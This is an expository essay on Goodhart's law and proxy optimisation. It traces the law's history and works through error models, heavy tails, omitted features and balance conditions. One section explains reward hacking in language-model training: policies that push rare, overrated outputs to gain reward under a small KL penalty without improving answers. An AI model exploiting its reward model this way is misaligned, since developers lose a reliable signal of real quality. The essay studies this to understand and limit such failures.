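# Optimising proxy measures and losing the ability to judge outcomes

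## True value, proxy measures and optimisation

People and organisations often care about something they cannot measure, so they measure something close to it and try to raise that instead. For example, a university department that wants good research may count its members' publications. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes how this can improve the research at first and then make it worse, even as the number of publications keeps rising. The research improves at first because people who were writing little now write more. But time is limited and the count doesn't measure originality or significance, so members stop spending time on them and send journals variations of one paper.

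*True value*, written V, is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people whose interests are at stake. In this case, it is how good the research is by the department's own standards. The *proxy*, written U, is the measure used in place of V because V is hard to measure or state. The *evaluator* is whoever judges how good an outcome is, such as a senior colleague who reads the papers, an outside panel or, in AI training, another model. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people select or change outcomes to score well on the proxy.

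*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as a variation on one procedure, which takes a set of options and a function that scores them, then chooses an option with a high score. The pressure this applies can vary. In the basic model of *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the optimiser sets a threshold and admits only those states of the world whose proxy score reaches it. A department that interviews only candidates with at least forty papers therefore applies much more pressure than one that requires ten. A department could also leave hiring unchanged and pay a bonus per paper, which changes what people do rather than selecting among people as they are.

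A proxy can differ from true value in several ways. It may cover only some of the things that matter, as the publication count does, or cover all of them but weigh them wrongly. It may also measure something that nobody values in itself but that happens to correlate with what they do value. Proxies are still useful because, as Neth points out, they let people make decisions when true value is too complicated to measure. A department has to hire somebody even if every available measure is imperfect.

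### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that central banks in the early 1970s began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income up to then. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust could explain some of this, but to Goodhart the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the measures that the authorities had chosen to target.

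Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which hosted the conference and published its papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first appearance of the law. The paper, reprinted in *Monetary Theory and Practice* (Goodhart, 1984), reviews the troubles of a British system of monetary management introduced in 1971. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". By his own account, this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he never expected anyone to use it seriously.

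Goodhart contrasts his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy alters the behaviour that economists used to estimate their models. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and is somewhat broader, because the authorities respond to targets too. Once they have announced a target, they want to be seen to hit it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

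Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a similar claim about social indicators. Manheim and Garrabrant quote it in full and think he arguably made the point before Goodhart. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence covers only something like the first of these effects. The second is that the schooling or policing itself deteriorates, whereas a statistical relationship can collapse without anyone being worse off.

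The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit in British universities. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating a line from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996): "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In her next sentence, she adds that the more people come to expect a good examination result, the less the results distinguish one candidate from another. Strathern did believe that audit was damaging universities, but her famous sentence is about the loss of information. Anyone who cites it as a finding that targets do harm is attributing Campbell's idea to her.

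Goodhart's own wording would probably be too strong without the words "tend to". The essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the correlation survived after governments pressed food workers and schoolchildren to wash their hands. This is presumably because hand-washing helps prevent disease and is hard to do without getting that benefit. If a government instead paid restaurants for every hand-wash they recorded, the records would probably be a less reliable indicator of disease levels.

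### What a utility function is

Saying that the research "got worse" assumes that outcomes can be ordered from worse to better. A utility function makes this order explicit by giving better outcomes higher numbers. V and U are both utility functions. Nobody has to be able to write V down. Neth allows it to include fairness, beauty or anything else that makes an outcome better, as long as there is some answer to how much of one is worth how much of another.

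Different sets of utility numbers can represent the same preferences, so the numbers carry less information than they appear to. Suppose a weak year for the department has utility 1, an ordinary year 2 and an excellent year 4. Multiplying each number by ten and adding fifty gives 60, 70 and 90, which represent the same preferences. The excellent year has twice the utility of the ordinary one on the first scale but not on the second. On both scales, though, the step from ordinary to excellent is twice the step from weak to ordinary. Choices between gambles also stay the same. An even chance of a weak or an excellent year is better than a certain ordinary year on both scales, averaging 2.5 against 2 on the first and 75 against 70 on the second.

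In decision theory, a utility function u is normally unique only up to a change of the form v = au + b, where a is positive. The choice of b moves the zero and the choice of a sets the size of the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A negative utility therefore does not by itself mean that an outcome is bad. Nor does a utility of 70 for one person and 60 for another show that the first is better off. This is one reason why bargaining theory measures each party's gains from a disagreement point, which is what that party gets if the talks fail. Changing the zero or the unit never changes whether one outcome is worse than another by the same person's standards.

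### Four causes

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by what breaks the link between proxy and goal. In the *regressional* case, anyone who selects for a high proxy score also selects for the error in it. For example, the candidate with the longest publication list is probably productive, but probably also had some luck with referees. In the *extremal* case, selection reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule learned in ordinary weather that links measured speed to damage fails in a storm.

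In the *causal* case, the optimiser's own intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are connected, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. In the *adversarial* case, other people exploit the measure for their own goals. The standard example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the number of cobras increased.

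The categories overlap, and the same act can fall into different ones depending on who set the policy. Altering marks is causal if the teacher who does it also set the policy, but adversarial if the teacher answers to a school board that set it. A department that hires and pays by publication count could easily meet all four at once if some candidates were lucky, a few people at the top of the list had high output for quite different reasons from everyone else, the head counted conference abstracts as papers, and staff split one result across five papers.

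The classification helps explain what went wrong, but it does not predict how large the harm will be. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and that relationship can weaken a great deal with little harm. In one of their examples, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, and scores on two tests then probably correlate less than they used to. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the overall result is not necessarily worse than if the teacher had done nothing. Estimating the harm requires knowing how strongly the proxy is being optimised, how its errors are distributed and what it leaves out.

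### Three claims of different strength

Manheim and Garrabrant open by describing the failure as the point where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", and those are different things. Discussions of Goodhart's law often run together three claims:

- The outcome with the best proxy score is not the outcome with the most true value.
- Past some point, more optimisation brings no further gain in true value.
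- Enough optimisation leaves things worse than they were at the start.

A numerical example from Neth shows the difference between true value and a proxy. True value is the sum of two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), so V = x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, U = x. Resources are limited so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, which means each further unit of a good takes twice the resources of the one before. Neither good can go below zero. Dividing resources evenly gives the best feasible outcome, with x and y both about 3.32 and V about 6.64. Putting everything into happiness gives the highest proxy score, with x about 4.25, y at zero and V about 4.25.

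Neth considers two starting points, (3, 3) and (2, 2), but does not specify the route from start to finish. The middle rows below follow one natural route, on which the optimiser spends all the unused resources on happiness before it starts taking from beauty.

| Stage | From (3, 3) | V | From (2, 2) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6.00 | (2, 2) | 4.00 |
| Nothing left unspent | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6.00 |
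| Most beauty traded away | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| Highest possible U | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

The proxy score rises at every step on both routes. True value rises to a peak and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, a stage called *overoptimisation*. Both routes end with true value far below the 6.64 that was available, but only the route from (3, 3) ends with less than it started with. Starting from (2, 2), maximising the proxy score still gives slightly more true value than doing nothing, although stopping at the peak would have given much more than either.

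The weakest claim can also hold without the others. In the simplest regressional model, the proxy equals true value plus normally distributed noise. If true value is also normally distributed and independent of the noise, a stricter threshold keeps raising the average true value of the candidates that pass it, but by less than it raises their average score. There is therefore no point at which the optimiser should stop, even though the top scorer is often not the best candidate.

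The practical advice depends on which claim is true. If the top scorer is merely not the best, it is reasonable to keep using the proxy and discount the results. If gains run out at some point, it makes sense to look for that point and stop there. There is reason to regret using the proxy at all only if the outcome is worse than the starting position. Showing this requires a comparison with that position, which people who complain about targets do not always provide. If a department's research stops improving under a publication target, that alone does not show that the department would have done better without the target.

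All of this assumes that somebody can tell when true value has fallen. In Neth's department, a colleague who reads the five near-identical papers will notice. But suppose the same pressure moves the department's work into a specialism so remote that neither its members nor any referee can say whether a result is important. The number of papers rises as before. The research may be worthless or excellent, and because the department cannot find out which, it has no grounds for either changing the target or keeping it. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on AI alignment, uses the term *Goodhart boundary* for the limit beyond which an agent can no longer assess the value of outcomes. Optimising a proxy can therefore lead to bad outcomes and, as a separate failure, to outcomes that nobody involved can judge.

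## When the proxy is true value plus error

How much harm a proxy does depends partly on how large its errors can get. The simplest way to study this is to write the proxy score as true value plus an error, U = V + X, and assume that the error is independent of true value. Knowing a candidate's true value then doesn't help predict whether the proxy overrates it. This is the regressional case, where high scores are partly due to luck.

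### Normal errors

Suppose that V and X both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, and that a candidate has a score of u. Any true value v could lie behind that score, as long as the error made up the difference, u − v. The probability of each combination is proportional to

exp(−v² / 2var(V)) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2var(X)).

The left-hand factor is largest when v is near zero, because extreme true values are rare. The right-hand factor is largest when v is near u, because extreme errors are rare too. Multiplying them and completing the square gives a normal distribution for v, with its centre at

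E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If the true value and the error each have a variance of 1, the expected true value is half the score, so a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error had a variance of 9, the same score would imply an expected true value of only 0.4.

Anyone who expects a true value of 4 will probably be disappointed. But 2 is still well above the average of zero, and a score of 6 implies a true value of about 3. The *Goodhart's Curse* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in this case.

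### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

This disappointment also occurs in auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. The winner then either pays more than the tract is worth or, in the milder version, earns less than it expected.

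Thaler describes an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to MBA students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. In one analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, the average loss was $192,128 per lease. In another, which used a lower discount rate and differed in other assumptions, the firms made money. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

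Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens without rival bidders, whenever someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Their 2007 correction, which replaces figures from a faulty simulation, gives a disappointment of 0.54 and a 73% chance of picking the best option when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 and 92% when they are two apart.

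Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts from a prior, meaning a belief about how good options of this kind usually are, and moves each estimate towards it. In the normal model with equal variances, this halves every score. The same option still ranks first, but the decision-maker no longer expects too much of it.

The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. In one of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Choosing the highest estimate picks a bad action about nine times in ten and averages roughly −$17, whereas choosing at random would average −$5. Optimisation can do harm here because the worst options have the largest errors, so the errors are not independent of true value.

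Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to AI under the name *Goodhart's curse*. A powerful system that optimises U will tend to end up in places where U is well above V, because high scores are more common there. According to Arbital, the Bayesian remedy depends on a prior and on estimates of the noise, and a wide enough search will tend to find the flaws in those as well. *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* makes a similar objection and recommends calibration, which means checking past estimates against results and correcting any consistent bias. Calibration should help with scores that come up often, but much less with extreme scores that have rarely or never come up.

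### Heavy-tailed errors

The conclusion that more selection always helps depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. A normal distribution has a light tail. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, X has a heavy tail if, for every positive s, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

The difference is in how much a higher true value helps a candidate pass a threshold t. A candidate with true value v needs an error of at least t − v. Suppose the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold is 4. An ordinary candidate, with v = 0, needs an error of at least 4, which happens about three times in 100,000. A good candidate, with v = 2, needs an error of at least 2 and passes about 700 times as often. At a threshold of 10, the good candidate passes about 80 million times as often.

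Suppose instead that the error has a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. At a threshold of 10, the ordinary candidate passes once in 1,000 attempts and the good candidate once in 512. At a threshold of 100, the good candidate's chance is only 6% higher than the ordinary candidate's. Almost everyone who passes has an error so large that an ordinary candidate would have passed with it too. The top scorers are therefore close to a random sample of all candidates, and their average true value is close to the average for all candidates.

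This reasoning assumes that few candidates can pass on true value alone, so true value needs a light tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, under a slightly stronger definition of heavy tails, by splitting true value into four ranges. Very bad candidates hardly matter because they need larger errors than everyone else to pass. Candidates good enough to pass with almost no help from error are too rare to matter. So are those who combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, since that takes two unlikely events at once. This leaves the ordinary candidates, who all have nearly the same chance of passing.

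The table compares the two kinds of error when V is normal with variance 1 and each error has variance 0.75. The heavy-tailed error is the one with the 1/x³ tail.

| Share of candidates kept | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 9.5% | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| 2.8% | 1.74 | 1.11 |
| 0.56% | 2.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.11% | 2.53 | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 3.75 | 0.03 |

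Keeping about a tenth of the candidates works almost equally well whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Keeping far fewer is overoptimisation if the error is heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", though the name overstates the harm. The average true value eventually falls back to where it was before selection. If the error is independent of true value, no amount of optimisation can push the average any lower, because a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold.

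Kwa and colleagues prove that stricter selection raises average true value without limit if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) covers the borderline case of exponential errors, with a true value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Once the selection threshold is above 1, raising it further neither helps nor hurts, because a better candidate's relative advantage in passing it stays constant.

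El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a practical warning based on their results for power-law errors, a heavy-tailed family that includes the 1/x³ example. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, they suggest that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is just under half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is only a rough guide, and it comes from a case where the goal has an upper limit. When the goal also has a power-law tail, the damage can start much later. In one of their calculations, it began only when about one in four million candidates was selected. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the score remains an excellent guide however strict the selection.

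### Penalties for moving away from the starting point

AI developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer. The predicted rating is the proxy. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much training has changed the probabilities of the model's outputs. If an output x had probability Q(x) before training and has P(x) now, the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs. Developers hope that a model kept close to its starting point will keep producing answers whose ratings the reward model can predict reliably.

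Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail. However high the target for average reward and however small the limit on KL divergence, some way of choosing outputs exceeds the target and stays within the limit. They take all outputs with a reward above t and raise their combined probability to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average reward when t is large. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those outputs' probability has increased.

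With the 1/x³ tail, c = 10 and t = 1,000, the model produces these outputs 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With t = 1,000,000, it produces them 0.001% of the time and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats, while the average reward still rises by about 10 or more. If the tail were exponential, the divergence would stay near 10 nats in both cases. With the 1/x³ tail, the distribution changes so little that the average of a light-tailed true value can barely move. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high without any improvement in the answers.

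The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, so true value could grow too. They prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, true value grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence. A model that has reached the cap could still raise its reward by making rare, badly overrated answers more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. Limiting the reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it could introduce new errors. For example, a trading system with limited rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

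Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings from a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of more than 13, far from the theorem's gains at low KL divergence.

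These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but they do not prove it, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. However, earlier experiments had found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true value, which independent, light-tailed errors should not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

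### Errors that depend on true value

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the error is independent of the true value. Measures tend to go wrong in particular situations. For example, a publication count may be roughly fair to most researchers but far too generous to those who split each result across five papers, and their papers are likely to be worse than average.

Reducing the error can make the outcome worse. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with variance 1. The error has a variance of 4 for candidates whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and everyone else's score equals their true value. If the error had a variance of 4 for everyone, the average true value of top scorers would rise without limit as selection became stricter. Here it approaches a limit, because nearly all the very high scores belong to middling candidates with large errors.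 Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but working the example through gives 1, since the middling candidates closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. With either limit, strict selection achieves much less than it would with the larger error, although the measure is now perfectly accurate for the best candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse outcomes. As the threshold rises, the outcomes that score above it get worse, and their average true value falls without limit.

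El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose measure of success underestimates how habit-forming the recommendations are. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, although another version had a true score of 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they do not present it as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with true value across all the options and still be badly wrong about the one it ranks highest.

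Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify cases by what happens to true value under extreme selection:

- *Benign*: the correlation between score and true value disappears among the top scorers, but their average true value still rises to its maximum.
- *Weak*: average true value stays below some level that is short of the maximum.
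- *Strong*: average true value falls to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic case counts only as "weak" by these definitions. Usage is not settled, though, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper uses "strong" for any case where further optimisation is harmful.

When V and X are both normal with covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that candidates above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

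m × (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c).

Setting c to zero gives the same fraction as in the independent case. They conclude that the effect is still benign under dependence when both tails are light. But they assume that true value varies more than error, and the conclusion fails without this assumption. If var(V) = 1, var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, so the expected true value at a score of 4 is −1. Stricter selection then steadily lowers the expected true value, even though every distribution involved is normal.

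In their example of the strong case, true value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true value is close to 0. Selecting hard enough brings average true value down towards 0, which is worse than not selecting. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent model would suggest. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing which outcomes have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

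### Knowing only that an error exists

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, shows in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) that the possibility of error is not in itself a reason to optimise a proxy less, though people sometimes treat it as one. He imagines an agent that knows the proxy and knows that true value differs from it by an unknown correction, with each possible correction exactly as likely as its opposite. For any plan, the corrections cancel out on average, so the plan's expected true value equals its proxy score. The agent should therefore maximise the proxy as if there were no error.

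The argument is valid, but its assumption is stronger than it sounds. It assumes that, whatever score the agent sees, the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. In the normal model, the score is equally likely to be above or below any given true value, and a score of 4 is much more likely to be too high than too low. The highest score is still the best choice in that model, but not in the one with heavy-tailed error, where the agent would do better to choose a candidate with a fairly good score than one with an extremely high score.

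Armstrong doesn't think that people who worry about Goodhart's law are in this agent's position. In his example, a factory's true goal is the number of nails it makes, but it counts straight pieces of metal. The opposite correction would make the goal twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. People who invoke the law usually also believe that maximising the proxy would turn out worse than some default plan. This belief rules out most of the possible corrections, and those that remain no longer cancel, so the agent has a reason to do something other than maximise the proxy.

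How much this helps is unclear. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* objects that the agent has learned only that one plan is bad, and can look for another that scores about as high and does similar damage. Armstrong accepts that the agent would need other information to work out the true goal. In the factory, it would need to know what makes a piece of metal a nail, which the count leaves out.

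## When the proxy leaves out something that matters

A proxy can measure everything it covers perfectly and still do harm, because raising its score uses up resources that other things need. In Neth's example, the proxy measures happiness correctly but omits beauty, which competes with happiness for the same resources. The example is a small case of the general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper is about AI systems with incomplete objectives, but its model applies equally well to a university department. Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts that reward only some of an employee's tasks.

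### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In the model, the world is a list of features. More of any feature is better, other things equal, and each has a minimum level. Raising any feature uses limited resources. True value V depends on all the features, but the proxy U depends on only some. The optimiser moves through states that the resources allow until U is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route it takes.

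Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level there. To see why, suppose a department that counts publications has settled, but the originality of its papers is still above the minimum. Making the papers slightly less original would save time that the department could spend on more papers. This would raise U, because U depends on the number of papers but not on their originality. So U was not yet at its maximum, and the process had not settled.

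The proof holds no matter how important the omitted feature is. It requires only that the optimiser can increase one feature by reducing another. Neth points out that it also applies to a proxy that nobody values in itself. Suppose people want x but measure y because the two have been correlated in the past. If both use the same resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum. This is one explanation of why correlations break down under optimisation pressure.

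Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two features the proxy counts.

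The table shows one possible route, assuming that no feature can go below zero and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The site passes through the best possible state before ending in a bad one. By the time U reaches 14, true value is back where it started, and the last 1% increase in U lowers V by nearly two units. During that increase, diversity and well-being each lose their last unit, while revenue and engagement each gain only 0.07.

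### When the loss has no limit

The website's loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where omitted features can fall much further. It depends on a condition about the states that the available resources allow and that have at least some chosen level of true value, ignoring the features' lowest possible levels. However low the chosen level, the set of these states must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not extend infinitely far in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world worse than the chosen level.

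According to the theorem, compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. This means that for any chosen level of true value and any omitted feature, there is a threshold such that if the feature can fall below it, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value down to the chosen level or lower. The proof that compactness implies this harm starts from the state with the highest U in the compact set, which exists because the set is compact. If an omitted feature can fall further from there, the optimiser can trade some of it for a counted feature and raise U again. The highest U overall must therefore lie outside the set, where true value is below the chosen level.

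In Neth's example, 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, so happiness (x) stays below about 4.32. If beauty (y) could fall without limit, the optimiser would keep lowering beauty for smaller and smaller gains in happiness. True value would be about −5.7 with beauty at −10 and about −95.7 with beauty at −100.

This pattern comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true value gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this takes:

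sensitivity of x = (∂V/∂x) / (∂C/∂x), where C is the cost.

Sensitivity falls if people value each extra unit of a feature less, or if each extra unit costs more. Compactness is guaranteed if three conditions hold. As each feature grows, its sensitivity must never rise and must approach zero. V and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one per feature. The cost of an extra unit must never fall below some positive minimum.

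With constant returns, the choice of proxy matters more. In another of Neth's examples, x + y cannot exceed 5, neither can go below zero, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Putting everything into y gives a true value of 10, the highest possible, so the proxy does no harm. Letting x go below zero doesn't change this, because each unit of x given up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much. But if the proxy were x instead, and y could fall without limit, each unit of y traded for x would lose value and the harm would be unlimited. So an incomplete proxy is harmless under constant returns if it happens to count the feature that adds the most value per unit of resources. This doesn't hold with diminishing returns, because even that feature eventually becomes a poor use of resources.

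### Balance instead of compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that optimising the proxy makes the overall outcome worse. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, but maximising happiness from a start of (2, 2) raises true value from 4 to about 4.25. Beauty reaches its minimum of zero before the losses cancel the earlier gains. If beauty could fall to −0.3, true value would end at about 3.96, lower than it started.

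Compactness is too strong an assumption because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true value can never fall below some level, the set of feasible states at or above that level includes every feasible state, even those with arbitrarily low features, so it extends infinitely far. Neth demonstrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which keeps all outcomes in the same order but confines true value to between 0 and 1. Maximising happiness from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but compactness no longer holds.

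The second objection applies more to how people might use the theorem than to the theorem itself. If true value has a lower limit, losses cannot be unlimited. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also present compactness as a general condition for overoptimisation, which can occur without unlimited losses.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
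- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Both rely on the first theorem, which shows that maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum. Given that result, Minimal Balance implies that the state with the best proxy score is not the best state, and Actual Balance implies that the process ends in a worse state than it started in. In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds from either start, because the best state has about 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a true value above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

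To motivate Minimal Balance, Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy is like a deal that suits only some of the parties, whereas a deal that is good for everyone would probably give something to at least one of those the proxy leaves out. Actual Balance requires the present situation to be at least somewhat well-rounded. Neither condition needs precise utility numbers, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. Both therefore still hold after the change to a scale between 0 and 1.

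Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because given the first theorem, it is almost the claim that the final state is worse than the first. It is still useful because it makes clear what has to be argued in a particular case. Surely no number of completely insignificant papers would be worth more than the research a department does now. But a bus company that measures punctuality and ignores the comfort of its seats could well end up better off than it started.

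Neth also measures the loss from optimising the proxy in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the highest possible true value minus the true value at the proxy's maximum, or about 2.4 in the example. The *actual proxy loss* is the starting true value minus the true value at the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). If finding out and pursuing what really matters would use up more than 2.4 units of true value, the proxy is still the better choice.

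These results describe the state that the process approaches in the long run, but not how fast it gets there or what happens on the way. On one route from (3, 3), happiness can rise from 3 to 4 without true value falling below its starting level of 6, and all the net harm comes from the last quarter of a unit of increase in happiness. On another route, true value could fall from the first step. Somebody who stops optimising early may therefore never see the harm, but neither condition indicates when to stop.

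### When returns do not diminish

It can be right to pursue one possible goal and ignore another entirely. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can stand on a left, middle or right square and move one square per turn. The robot thinks there is a 50.1% chance that its goal is to spend turns on the left square and a 49.9% chance that its goal is to spend them on the right. Each turn on the correct square is worth 1. The robot does best to go left and stay there, for an expected reward of 0.501 per turn. If it walked back and forth, it would average only 0.25, because it would spend half its time in the middle.

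Armstrong points out that a supporter of the right-hand goal would have accepted this policy before learning which goal was more likely, even though it seems wrong for such a small difference in probability to decide everything. Each goal had an equal chance of being the favourite, and splitting the robot's time between them would have wasted turns.

This depends on every turn on a square being worth the same. Armstrong then changes the reward for a further turn to 1/(1 + log n), where n is the number of turns already spent on that square. With natural logarithms, a further turn is worth only about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. If the robot discounts future rewards and gives both goals some probability, its best policy is now to keep returning to both squares forever.

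That protects the less likely goal less than it seems to. A robot that was 99% confident in the left-hand goal would spend more than 10^42 turns on the left before first visiting the right, because a turn on the right has an expected value of at most 0.01. For the protection to work, returns must diminish quickly enough to matter within the time available.

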